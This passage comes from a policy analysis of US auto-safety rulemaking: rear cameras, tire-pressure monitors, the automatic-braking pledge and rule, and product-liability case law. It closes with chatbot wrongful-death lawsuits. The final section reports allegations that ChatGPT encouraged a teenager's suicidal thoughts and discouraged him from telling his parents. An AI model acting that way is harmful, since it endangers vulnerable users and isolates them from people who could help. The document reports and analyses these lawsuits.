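3. The share of drivers who then avoid the collision. Researchers measured this by surprising reversing drivers with an object that had a picture of a child on it. With a camera, 37% avoided it.

The result was 28% for the narrower camera and 33% for the wider one. It was 8% for parking sensors, partly because many drivers ignored the warning or paused and then kept reversing. It was zero for extra mirrors, since they helped nobody avoid the object in 20 tests.

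Applied to 210 deaths, these percentages imply that cameras would save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle had one, which NHTSA expected by about 2054. Most of that benefit did not depend on the rule. About 57% of model year 2014 vehicles had cameras, and NHTSA projected 73% for 2018, so it credited the rule only with equipping the other 27%.

| Effect of equipping the remaining 27% | NHTSA's estimate |
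|---|---|
| Cost per vehicle without a suitable screen | $132 to $142 |
| Cost per vehicle with a screen | $43 to $45 |
| Total cost per year | $546 million to $620 million |
| Value of benefits per year | $265 million to $396 million |
| Lives saved per year | 13 to 15 |
| Injuries prevented per year | 1,125 to 1,332 |
| Net cost per life saved, with injuries converted to an equivalent | $15.9 million to $26.3 million |

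NHTSA then valued a life at $6.1 million in such calculations. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that the rule was almost certainly one of the least cost-effective standards the agency had ever issued. As with stability control, some automakers may have installed cameras because they expected the rule, but counting those cameras would raise its costs as well as its benefits. If the market alone had reached only 59%, the rule would cost $827 million to $924 million a year and bring benefits of $398 million to $595 million.

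NHTSA replied that these figures left out a great deal, especially the grief of parents who accidentally kill their own children. It also argued that Congress had ordered it to address backovers and that no cheaper device worked. The agency lacked good evidence from real-world driving. Early insurance data showed no significant change in claims for Mercedes-Benz cars with cameras, and collision claims for Mazdas with cameras had risen. NHTSA reasonably gave these results little weight, because backovers are a tiny share of all insured crashes.

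The delay made the rule much cheaper. In 2010 NHTSA had expected it to cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion a year, assuming that only about 20% of vehicles would have cameras without the rule. Navigation and entertainment screens then became common, so many makers only had to add the camera. By 2013 Honda had made cameras standard on 94% of its vehicles. The final rule required 10% of new vehicles to comply from May 2016, 40% from May 2017 and all from May 2018. The industry had already passed 40% before NHTSA issued the rule.

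The delay also led to deaths, though probably fewer than campaigners said. Public Citizen cites a department estimate of 237 to 280 preventable deaths, but a rough calculation from the final rule's figures gives a lower number. Full compliance came in May 2018 instead of September 2014. At the adoption rates NHTSA projected, the vehicles sold without cameras between those dates would equal about 1.2 years of total sales. If equipping 27% of each year's sales saves 13 to 15 lives a year, equipping all those vehicles would have saved about 60 to 70 lives before they wore out.

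### Three kinds of order in one law

The 2008 Act covered two other dangers to children: cars that roll away when a child moves the gear lever, and power windows that close on a child. Congress worded each order differently.

| Danger | What the Act said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cars rolling away | Automatic cars made for sale after September 1, 2010, must need a foot on the brake to shift out of park | The requirement applied without a NHTSA rule |
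| Backovers | NHTSA "shall prescribe" a standard within 36 months | NHTSA issued the rule after 73 months |
| Closing windows | NHTSA must consider requiring windows that reverse when blocked, and decide within 30 months | NHTSA withdrew its proposal in 2011 |

Wording explains only part of the difference. The brake requirement was easy to write into law because automakers had agreed to it in 2006 and about 80% of cars already complied. An earlier version of the window bill, the *Cameron Gulbransen Kids and Cars Safety Act of 2007* (2007), would have required reversing windows, but Congress weakened this to a duty to consider them.

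That change let NHTSA lawfully avoid issuing a rule. It had already required safer window switches, and it found few serious injuries left to prevent. It proposed to require automatic reversal only on windows that close fully at one touch, which automakers were already providing, and estimated that the rule would have no costs or benefits. Members of Congress complained, but NHTSA dropped the proposal and nobody sued.

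### The meaning of "a tire"

In 2000 the tire maker Firestone recalled millions of tires, many of them on Ford Explorer SUVs, after treads came off at speed and caused fatal crashes. Congress responded within months by passing the TREAD Act without opposition. One provision ordered NHTSA to require a system that warns drivers of underinflated tires. NHTSA had dropped the same idea in 1981 because the available devices were unreliable or too expensive.

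Makers could now choose between two technologies. Direct systems put a pressure sensor in each tire. Indirect systems compared wheel speeds using the antilock brake sensors that about two-thirds of new vehicles already had. Indirect systems cost about $13 a vehicle instead of $66 but caught only about half of all cases of low tire pressure. NHTSA estimated that direct systems would save 124 lives a year and indirect systems 79.

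NHTSA drafted a final rule that would have allowed only direct tire monitors after four years. The White House budget office sent it back in February 2002, arguing that indirect systems were cheaper and that allowing them would encourage carmakers to fit antilock brakes to more cars. NHTSA answered that no company would spend $240 on antilock brakes to save $53 on tire monitors, and that it had no reliable evidence that antilock brakes reduced deaths in cars. But it compromised, and the rule it issued that June let carmakers choose either system for the first three years. Those choosing the indirect kind had to warn owners in the manual that it might miss half of all cases of low tire pressure.

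Public Citizen and other safety groups sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Mineta* (2003) the federal appeals court in New York struck down the indirect option. The TREAD Act called for a warning when "a tire" was significantly underinflated, and the judges held that a system that failed half the time did not comply. They also found the choice arbitrary, because NHTSA had favored the cheaper system without properly comparing its costs with its benefits.

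The ruling on the Act's wording barred NHTSA from keeping the weaker option, and the agency could not abandon the rule because Congress had ordered one. In 2005 it reissued the rule without the weaker option. Runge, by then NHTSA's administrator, told Congress that every new vehicle would already have had the monitors if the White House had accepted the original plan.

Public Citizen sued again, this time joined by tire makers. They objected that the revised rule gave systems 20 minutes to warn the driver and did not cover replacement tires. A different appeals court dismissed the case without considering these objections. It held that neither Public Citizen nor the tire makers had standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that would entitle them to sue.

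### How many orders are overdue

NHTSA normally issues rules late. *Traffic Safety* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 22 rules that Congress had ordered in 2012 and 2015. By April 2022 NHTSA had finished six, each between about five months and nearly six years late. It had not started three of the others.

NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* gives a more favorable total. By December 2024, the agency had completed 38 of the 57 rulemakings Congress had ordered in three laws: 17 of 21 from the 2012 law, 17 of 25 from the 2015 law, and 4 of 11 from the 2021 law. The four completed under the 2021 law included the automatic braking rule for light vehicles.

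The two totals aren't comparable. GAO left out minor changes and rules that involved no real policy decision, so it counted 22 orders in the 2012 and 2015 laws where NHTSA counted 46. NHTSA's total also includes orders that did not require a final rule. For example, NHTSA marked an order on seatback strength as complete after publishing an early notice asking for comments, which was all Congress had required by that stage. But NHTSA did become more productive, issuing 37 final rules in three years, partly thanks to extra money in the 2021 law.

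There seems to be no official total newer than the December 2024 figures, which the Congressional Research Service was still using in March 2026. The 2021 law requires regular status reports, but GAO noted that NHTSA had not published the next one by January 21, 2026.

GAO's interviews with NHTSA staff and outside experts pointed to three main causes of delay:

- **Priorities.** Of the 47 rulemakings NHTSA began between fall 2017 and fall 2020, 42 were deregulatory. By contrast, it required seat belts on motor coaches less than five months after the deadline, because it had made this a priority and begun work three years before Congress ordered it.
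- **Complexity.** A side-impact test for child seats needed a new test dummy and a new crash procedure. The rule was still unfinished in 2022, after more than ten years of work.
- **Resources.** Lawyers working on a rule about electronic recall notices also had to handle the recall of Takata airbags, which covered tens of millions of vehicles.

GAO also criticized NHTSA for setting milestones and time estimates for reviewing a draft rule but not for the earlier research and writing, which often take longest. NHTSA agreed to change this, but in March 2025 GAO found that the agency's new tracking system still seemed to cover only the review stage.

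In its own report, NHTSA attributes the delays mostly to the need for research and the demands of other rules. For the tire-pressure update that Congress ordered in 2015, it also points to the wording of the law. The updated rule must prevent drivers from resetting a monitor so that it stops detecting a soft tire, while still letting them reset it after rotating or replacing their tires. Nine years later, NHTSA was still working out how to satisfy both requirements.

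Further delays look likely. NHTSA's staff shrank by 30% between 2024 and January 2026, to 554, fewer than the roughly 600 it had in 2022. For fiscal year 2026 the administration requested 6.8% less than the agency had received the year before, and Congress provided $23 million less than that. The staffing figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many of the people who left wrote rules.

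### What an order changes

Without an order from Congress, NHTSA can usually let a proposal die by never deciding on it, because courts rarely review a failure to act. Officials in the Reagan administration used this tactic effectively. According to an engineer whose account Mashaw and Harfst repeat, staff once proposed requiring child-resistant hooks in rear seats at a cost of one dollar a car. The administrator kept sending the proposal back and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents. A deadline set by Congress makes such delay unlawful and gives outsiders grounds to sue, as they did over rear cameras.

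An order from Congress also helps protect the finished rule in court. In 1974 a federal appeals court struck down parts of NHTSA's labeling rule for retreaded tires because the agency had not justified them. It upheld the two parts that Congress had specifically required, explaining that "No administrative procedure test applies to an Act of Congress." Mashaw and Harfst think this is why carmakers never challenged the cost of the tire-pressure rule, even though NHTSA relied on a single study for how often underinflated tires cause crashes. But if Congress merely tells NHTSA to consider a rule, the agency must still defend its decision to issue one.

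A firmly worded order from Congress is good evidence that a rule will come, but its deadline is a poor guide to when. Congress attached no penalty to the 2011 deadline for rear cameras and let the department set a new one. The 2005 law that led to the stability control rule also allowed extensions of nearly all its rulemaking deadlines. A lawsuit can pressure a late agency, but someone with standing has to bring it, and the rear-camera suit came two and a half years after the deadline.

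## Voluntary pledges: automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking reached nearly every new car before any federal rule required it. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make it standard, and by August 2023 all of them had met the main deadline. By then Congress had ordered a rule anyway. The rule NHTSA issued in 2024 requires much more than the pledge did, and carmakers have challenged it through petitions and a lawsuit.

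### How the system works

An automatic braking system uses radar, cameras or lasers to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before a collision. A car traveling at 30 mph (44 feet per second) and 88 feet from a stopped vehicle has two seconds left. The system first warns the driver. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes (crash imminent braking). If the driver brakes too gently, it adds braking force (dynamic brake support).

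Higher speeds make this much harder, because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. The distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the car's speed and *a* is its deceleration. Braking hard, at 8 meters per second squared, a car needs about 6 feet to stop from 12 mph and about 100 feet from 50 mph. In slow traffic the computer can wait until a collision is almost certain, but at 50 mph it must act while the vehicle ahead is still 100 feet away and might yet turn off the road. Braking hard unnecessarily at that speed is dangerous.

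### Evidence from the road

By the time of the pledge, researchers had used insurance claims and police crash reports to compare cars with and without automatic braking. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT and IIHS Announce Historic Commitment from 10 Automakers* (2015) reported that the technology could reduce insurance injury claims by as much as 35%. IIHS (2016) estimated that systems meeting the pledge would prevent 40% of rear-end crashes. According to NHTSA, IIHS later raised this estimate to 50% for warning and braking together, and found that a warning alone prevented nearly a third. Automatic braking therefore prevents roughly a quarter of the rear-end crashes that a warning alone would not.

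As with stability control, careful drivers may have been more likely to buy automatic braking. But several of the studies examined Volvo's low-speed version, which came standard, so buyers had not chosen it separately. Researchers in Sweden and Britain also found benefits. By 2016, there was therefore good evidence that automatic braking prevents ordinary rear-end crashes.

The evidence that it saved lives was much weaker. In 2012 NHTSA estimated that crash imminent braking able to slow a car from 25 to 10 mph would save only 38 to 63 lives a year. According to 2019 figures in NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, about two-thirds of the fatal rear-end crashes in which a car or light truck hit the vehicle ahead happened on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with only a quarter of the crashes that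 caused injuries. This helps explain the low estimate, because a system that works only at city speeds will prevent many dents and neck injuries but few deaths.

### Negotiating the pledge

In September 2015, ten automakers, which accounted for 57% of the previous year's sales, agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard. They did not say when, or how well it would have to work. NHTSA and IIHS settled those terms over the following months in closed meetings with sixteen automakers, two trade groups and Canada's safety regulator. NHTSA met safety and consumer groups separately in January 2016.

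*Auto industry, regulators move slowly on automatic braking* (Lowy, 2016) describes the minutes of four meetings. By November 12, the negotiators were discussing systems that slowed a car by as little as 5 mph before impact, and an exemption for 5% of each maker's vehicles. The makers wanted the 5 mph figure, according to the Associated Press' *What We know about talks on car automatic braking systems* (2016). On December 9, some makers said they could not equip 95% of their vehicles until the model year beginning in September 2025. NHTSA and IIHS objected that nobody would see such a late date as "a serious effort", and the makers accepted 2022 for most vehicles.

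NHTSA and IIHS announced the pledge on March 17, 2016. The 20 makers that joined it accounted for more than 99% of the American market. Each made its own commitment, and NHTSA published them with a memorandum by Beuse (2016), in *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology*. The braking test used a stationary target and averaged five runs. A system could pass in either of two ways:

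- It slowed the car by more than 10 mph in a test at 12 mph or one at 24 mph.
- It slowed the car by more than 5 mph in both tests.

A car that barely passed under the option of slowing by 5 mph could still hit the target at 19 mph in the faster test. Because crash energy rises with the square of speed, braking would have removed only about 37% of the energy. The system also had to warn drivers early enough about a slower or braking vehicle, but the automakers left out NHTSA's warning test for a stopped vehicle.

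Cars and trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds when fully loaded had to reach the 95% share in the production year from September 2022 to August 2023. Makers could leave out police and emergency vehicles, models near a redesign or the end of production, and, for two more years, cars with manual transmissions. Trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds had until the production year beginning in September 2025. Each company would report its figures annually until it met the target. Under the pledge's terms, NHTSA remained free to take other steps to improve automatic braking.

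### The petition for a rule

In January 2016, while the talks were under way, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, petitioned the agency for a rule covering warnings and both kinds of automatic braking. After the pledge, they complained in another letter, the Center for Auto Safety's *January 12, 2016 Petition Requesting AEB Rulemaking* (2016), that a car could qualify by slowing from 12 mph to 2 mph, even if it still hit the vehicle ahead. Some Hondas on sale could already stop from 40 mph, and Europe's rating program tested for a full stop from 43.5 mph. NHTSA could not order a recall if a carmaker broke its promise.

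The petitioners also rejected the argument that a pledge would be faster. NHTSA had estimated that the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a rule could, but the transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, had recently said that rulemaking took three to four years, and the pledge gave makers more than six. This comparison makes the petitioners' case look stronger than it was, because Foxx was describing the time needed to issue a rule, and makers would then have needed time to comply. Claybrook conceded to Lowy that rulemaking was too slow. She blamed the White House's demands for elaborate cost-benefit analysis, but thought this rule could move faster because the technology already existed.

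NHTSA missed the 120-day deadline for answering the petition. The petitioners sued in November 2016, as Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* recounts. NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017, saying that it often took six to ten years to research a rule and apply it to all new vehicles, and that a fixed standard might hold back software that was still improving quickly. It expected the pledge and safety ratings together to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule. It therefore saw no market failure to correct and gave priority to other rules, though it said it could still write a rule on automatic emergency braking later.

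### How well the makers complied

Some carmakers installed automatic emergency braking much sooner than others. The table shows the percentage of each company's vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds that had a qualifying system. The carmakers reported these figures themselves, and each production year ends in August.

| Maker | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56% | 92% | 97% | 95%+ | 95%+ |
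| Honda | 30% | 86% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Ford | 2% | 65% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| General Motors | 20% | 29% | 47% | 73% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6% | 10% | 14% | 96% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 99% |

Four automakers had met the target by August 2019, according to IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019). A year later ten had, but IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) found that five others still had the system on less than half of their vehicles. The pledge had set no intermediate targets. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that Stellantis then raised its share of vehicles with the system from 43% in 2021 to more than 95% in 2022. By August 2023 all 20 automakers had reached 95%.

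Competition and safety ratings probably explain most of the early adoption. IIHS already required automatic braking for its highest safety award, and NHTSA had decided to recommend it to car buyers from model year 2018. The pledge best explains what the slowest companies did. In the last year before the deadline, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each raised the share of their vehicles with automatic braking by 24 to 26 percentage points, to between 96% and 99%. Buyer demand is unlikely to have jumped for four such different brands in the same year.

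Automakers installed automatic emergency braking less often where the pledge allowed it. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that General Motors had put the system on 6% of its trucks between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, but had already met the later target for its whole range because those trucks were a small part of its production. Ford had equipped 78% of its trucks in that class and Stellantis 47%, whereas a legal mandate would have applied to every truck.

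### The order from Congress and the 2024 rule

In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic braking and collision warnings on all new passenger vehicles, and left the agency to decide how well they must perform. NHTSA proposed a rule in June 2023 and published the final version in May 2024.

NHTSA's reasons contradicted much of what it had told the petitioners seven years earlier. The agency now argued that only a rule could ensure good systems on every vehicle. About 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had automatic braking, but the pledge did not require systems that worked at the speeds where most deaths and injuries occur. NHTSA had also promoted stability control and rear cameras through its ratings program, and during that time each had reached only about 70% of vehicles.

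The rule requires a car to avoid touching the vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph. In the proposal, the top test speed was 62 mph if the driver also braked and 50 mph if the driver did nothing. Cars must also avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness. More than three-quarters of pedestrian deaths occur in darkness. IIHS research suggests that existing pedestrian systems prevent 25% to 27% of pedestrian crashes. Outside the tests, automatic braking must work at speeds up to 90 mph when the obstacle is a vehicle and 45 mph when it is a pedestrian. Two more tests check that the car doesn't brake when nothing is in its way.

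NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. Most vehicles would need only better software, and 5% would need a second sensor. The cost per life saved, with injuries converted to equivalent lives, was $550,000 to $680,000, far below the $15.9 million or more for rear cameras. The low cost depends on better software being enough for most vehicles to meet the rule, which automakers dispute.

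| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by more than 10 mph from 12 or 24 mph, or by more than 5 mph from both | No contact at up to 62 mph |
| Test runs | Average of five | Must pass each run |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | No contact, in daylight or darkness |
| Vehicles covered | 95% of each maker's vehicles, with exemptions | All new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds |
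| Date | Production year from September 2022, or 2025 for the heaviest | September 2029, with a proposed move to 2031 |
| Enforcement | Makers' own reports and publicity | Government tests, recalls and fines |

### Can cars pass the test?

The makers' main trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider. It called stopping without contact from 62 mph "practically impossible with available technology", according to Reuters' *US rejects bid to rethink new automobile automatic emergency braking rules*. Test results provided good evidence for at least part of this claim. No vehicle met every requirement in NHTSA's 2020 tests. In tests of 2023 models, only one avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and even that car hit the target in some runs of the hardest test. The makers asked NHTSA to lower the top speeds, allow contact below about 6 mph,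 and let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven.

Insurers opposed the automakers, as they had over the airbag. Allstate, American Family and Farmers joined safety groups in a letter urging NHTSA to reject the Alliance's petition (American Public Health Association, 2024).

In its reply, NHTSA (2024) refused all of those changes, though it corrected an error in one pedestrian test and clarified some requirements. It acknowledged that the rule was technology-forcing, but argued that a rule can be practicable even if no single current vehicle meets every part of it. The best performer in its 2023 tests cost less than the average new car and had not been designed to meet the rule. Systems were also improving quickly. In IIHS tests at 43.5 mph, still well below 62 mph, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target in every run rose from 10% for 2023 models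 to 56% for 2024 models.

The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold. The new administration also delayed the November 2024 corrections, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. By April 2026, the litigation and a freeze on regulations had left automakers unsure when the rule would take effect or in what form, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

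On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. The agency also asked for evidence on needless braking and on whether the requirements are practicable, so the tests could change as well as the date. The public has 60 days to comment, and 2029 remains the legal deadline unless NHTSA issues a final rule changing it.

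Safety advocates objected the same day. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) called the delay unnecessary. The 2024 rule had given carmakers more than five years to comply, and about three remained. Some form of automatic braking was already on 90% of new cars. She also pointed out that the same department was speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking.

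The 90% figure doesn't refute the makers' objection, because most of those systems only had to meet the pledge's low-speed test. Self-driving cars may also carry more sensors than an ordinary car can at its price. But NHTSA's evidence for a delay is weak too. Makers had settled much of the design of their 2025 models before the rule appeared in May 2024, so those models are weak evidence of what the industry could build by 2029. If no vehicle met the rule early, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths over the lifetimes of the cars sold during the delay. The real number would be lower, since some makers would comply sooner.

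The rule also complicates the link between wide adoption and fast rulemaking seen with stability control. NHTSA finished it within 11 months of proposing it, although hardly any cars could meet its requirements. An order from Congress and strong evidence of benefit were enough to produce a demanding rule quickly. Resistance came after publication and has so far mainly threatened the compliance deadline.

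### Did the pledge speed up safety or delay the rule?

Supporters of the pledge can point out that nearly all new cars had automatic braking by August 2023, six years before the rule's original deadline and eight before the proposed new one. IIHS first estimated that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, and later raised these estimates to 42,000 and 20,000.

But the six-year gap overstates what the pledge achieved, because the pledge should be compared with a rule begun in 2016. NHTSA thought such a rule could take effect in 2025 at the earliest. Foxx's figure of three to four years for rulemaking, plus the typical four years of lead time, would give 2023 or 2024. The pledge therefore probably saved zero to three years compared with a rule that went smoothly. It may have saved more, because a rule begun in 2016 would have passed to an administration whose new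 rulemakings were mostly deregulatory.

Critics can point out that when NHTSA denied the petition, it gave the pledge as a reason not to start a rule. The agency proposed one only after Congress ordered it to, more than seven years after the petition. The 2003 side-impact pledge did not cause a similar delay, since NHTSA proposed a tougher rule within six months.

The 2016 pledge did not cover heavy trucks, so they offer a useful comparison. In October 2015 NHTSA granted a petition to begin a rule requiring automatic braking on trucks and buses over 10,000 pounds. It proposed that rule in June 2023, the same month it proposed the one for cars. The comparison isn't exact, because trucks brake differently and are made by different companies. Still, it suggests that a car rule would have moved slowly even without a pledge, and that changing priorities and limited staff delayed it more than the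 pledge did.

A rule issued soon after the petition would also have been much weaker than the 2024 rule. The petitioners wanted it to use the tests in NHTSA's rating and research programs, and the main test of braking without the driver's help started at 25 mph. Such a rule would have covered every vehicle and allowed recalls, but it would not have required cars to stop from 50 mph or to detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA judged those requirements practicable only after several more years of development. By then automakers had put sensors on most cars under the pledge, so the agency could expect better software to meet most of the new standard.

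The pledge therefore probably sped up basic automatic braking by a few years, mainly at the slowest companies, with little or no delay to the stronger rule. It worked because it specified a test, a share of vehicles and a date, and because NHTSA and IIHS published each company's results. Pledges by AI companies can be judged on the same features. However, the braking pledge did little to prevent deaths at high speed, which no maker had promised to address.

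## Injury lawsuits: what they did for cars and are doing for AI

No regulator could have enforced the braking pledge, but anyone hurt in a rear-end crash could sue the maker of a car that lacked automatic braking. Such a lawsuit doesn't require a safety statute or a final rule. If the threat of lawsuits is strong enough, we would expect companies to install a feature soon after it is shown to work, years before a mandate. Carmakers have faced that threat since the late 1960s, and chatbot companies have faced wrongful-death suits since 2024.

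### How common practice becomes evidence

Injured people usually sue for negligence or for a design defect, and often for both. To prove negligence, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. A design-defect claim concerns the product itself, so in many states they don't have to show that anyone was careless. Courts judge a design mainly by whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or by whether a feasible alternative would have reduced the risk enough to justify its cost.

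*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the leading case on what counts as reasonable care. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia toward New York met a gale off New Jersey, and two barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so both missed the storm warnings that sent other tugs into shelter. The trial judge found that carrying a receiver was almost universal practice. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, disagreed, since only one company supplied its tugs with sets. He held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which argues for applying negligence law to AI developers, points out that the ruling compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo.

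In 1947 Hand turned this reasoning into a formula, in another case about a barge (*United States v. Carroll Towing*). A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Stability control passes easily. NHTSA's lower estimate was that it would save 5,300 lives a year once about 240 million vehicles had it, or roughly one life for every 3,000 vehicles over 15 years of use. At $6.1 million per life, the value NHTSA used for rear cameras, P × L is about $2,000. B was $111 for a car that already had antilock brakes.

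Common practice still matters as evidence. Following it helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. A company that leaves out a safety feature that most of its competitors include will struggle to argue that its choice was reasonable, and a rival's product already on sale is good evidence that a safer design was feasible. Each company that adopts a feature therefore raises the legal risk for those that haven't. The pressure is weakest at the start, when few companies have the feature and injured people have few examples to cite.

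### Four car cases

Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in 1964 when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism into his head. He claimed that the car's design made his injuries worse, not that it caused the crash. General Motors replied that collisions were not part of a car's intended use, an argument another federal appeals court had accepted in 1966. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the Eighth Circuit rejected that argument, holding that crashes are foreseeable and that a maker must therefore take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. Most courts eventually agreed. Without this duty, a maker could have left out airbags, or any other feature that helps only after a crash has begun, with little legal risk.

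*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) raised the possible cost of losing an injury lawsuit. In 1972 a new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 mph. The fuel tank ruptured, and the fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness, and improvements costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in such a crash. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and a state appeals court upheld the reduced sum.

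Ford recalled 1.5 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats in June 1978, four months after the verdict. But NHTSA had made an initial finding of a defect in May, and a federal standard had limited fuel leaks in rear impacts since model year 1977. It is hard to say how much the verdict contributed to the recall.

The case also gave companies a reason to be careful about recording the risks they find in testing, because those records may become evidence against them. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz, in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), showed that the Grimshaw jury never saw the widely remembered Ford memo that weighed deaths at $200,000 each against an $11 repair. He also showed that Ford had prepared the memo for NHTSA and that it concerned rollovers across the whole industry. He still thought that jurors tend to punish a company for openly putting a price on lives, even though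 the formula for negligence requires this kind of comparison.

The other two cases concerned carmakers that had chosen the weaker of two options allowed by a federal standard. Alexis Geier was wearing her seat belt when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree in 1992, and she sued because the car had no airbag. The 1984 rule accepted automatic belts in place of airbags and applied to only a tenth of 1987 cars. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), five of the nine justices held that federal law blocked her claim. NHTSA had sought a gradual phase-in with a mix of devices, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have interfered with that plan. The ruling protected carmakers that followed the federal schedule from lawsuits claiming they should have installed airbags sooner.

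The Court limited this protection in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 collision while riding in an inner seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan that had only a lap belt. Her husband and daughter, who had lap-shoulder belts, survived. The federal standard allowed either kind in that seat, and the California courts dismissed the family's suit because of *Geier*. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. NHTSA had given makers a choice mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts there would be worth their cost, and it was not trying to keep both kinds in use. After *Williamson*, a maker that meets only the federal minimum can usually still be sued for omitting a better safety feature.

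Neither ruling could have sped up adoption of the feature in dispute. The Court decided *Geier* 13 years after Honda built the car and *Williamson* 18 years after Mazda built the minivan, and by then airbags and rear shoulder belts were already required in new vehicles. At most, such rulings change what manufacturers expect to happen if they delay the next feature.

### Whether liability sped adoption

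In a set of case studies, *Product Liability and Motor Vehicle Safety* (1991), the policy scholar John D. Graham found little evidence that the expansion of liability had been necessary for the safety improvements he examined. He thought consumer demand, regulation and engineers' professional standards would have brought them about anyway, but he concluded that liability had made some of them come sooner. In the same volume, the British crash researcher Murray Mackay argued that fear of lawsuits could make carmakers slower to introduce new devices, since each one gives people something new to sue over.

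Later scholars disagreed about how to read this evidence. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), used research on cars, among other products, to argue that liability adds little to the safety of widely sold goods because regulators and buyers already put strong pressure on manufacturers to make them safe. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the evidence was too thin to support that conclusion. Mashaw and Harfst, who doubt that federal rules added much, credit "product liability exposure and market pressures" without separating their effects.

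Automatic braking offers a rough way to separate the effect of lawsuits from that of the industry's pledge to install it. By August 2023, GM had installed it on nearly all its lighter vehicles but few of its heavier trucks, although the same injury law applied to both. This pattern matched the pledge, which set deadlines of September 2022 for the lighter vehicles and September 2025 for the heavier trucks. The comparison isn't clean, because heavier trucks also have different buyers and need separate engineering. Still, if the threat of lawsuits had been driving GM's decisions, the gap should have been much smaller. Similarly, Jaguar Land Rover still had no qualifying systems in 2020, despite years of good evidence that they prevent crashes.

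Liability seems to have been a secondary reason for carmakers to adopt safety features. It probably raised the cost of being the last company without a feature, and *Larsen* extended this to features that reduce injuries but don't prevent crashes. The evidence that liability led any carmaker to adopt a feature first is weak.

### Wrongful-death suits over chatbots

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, along with the company's founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of conversations with the app's characters. She claimed negligence, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. She said the app lacked effective age checks, limits on what the characters would say to minors, and a proper response when a user talked about suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge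 in Florida let most of her claims proceed.

On the day Garcia sued, Character Technologies announced new protections, including a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. In late 2025 it barred people under 18 from open-ended chats. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle, so a jury is unlikely to hear the case. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, still listed the case as active on February 18, perhaps because the settlement was not yet complete.

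Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The parents also allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. This comparison helps them argue that a safer design was feasible, because the example comes from OpenAI's own product.

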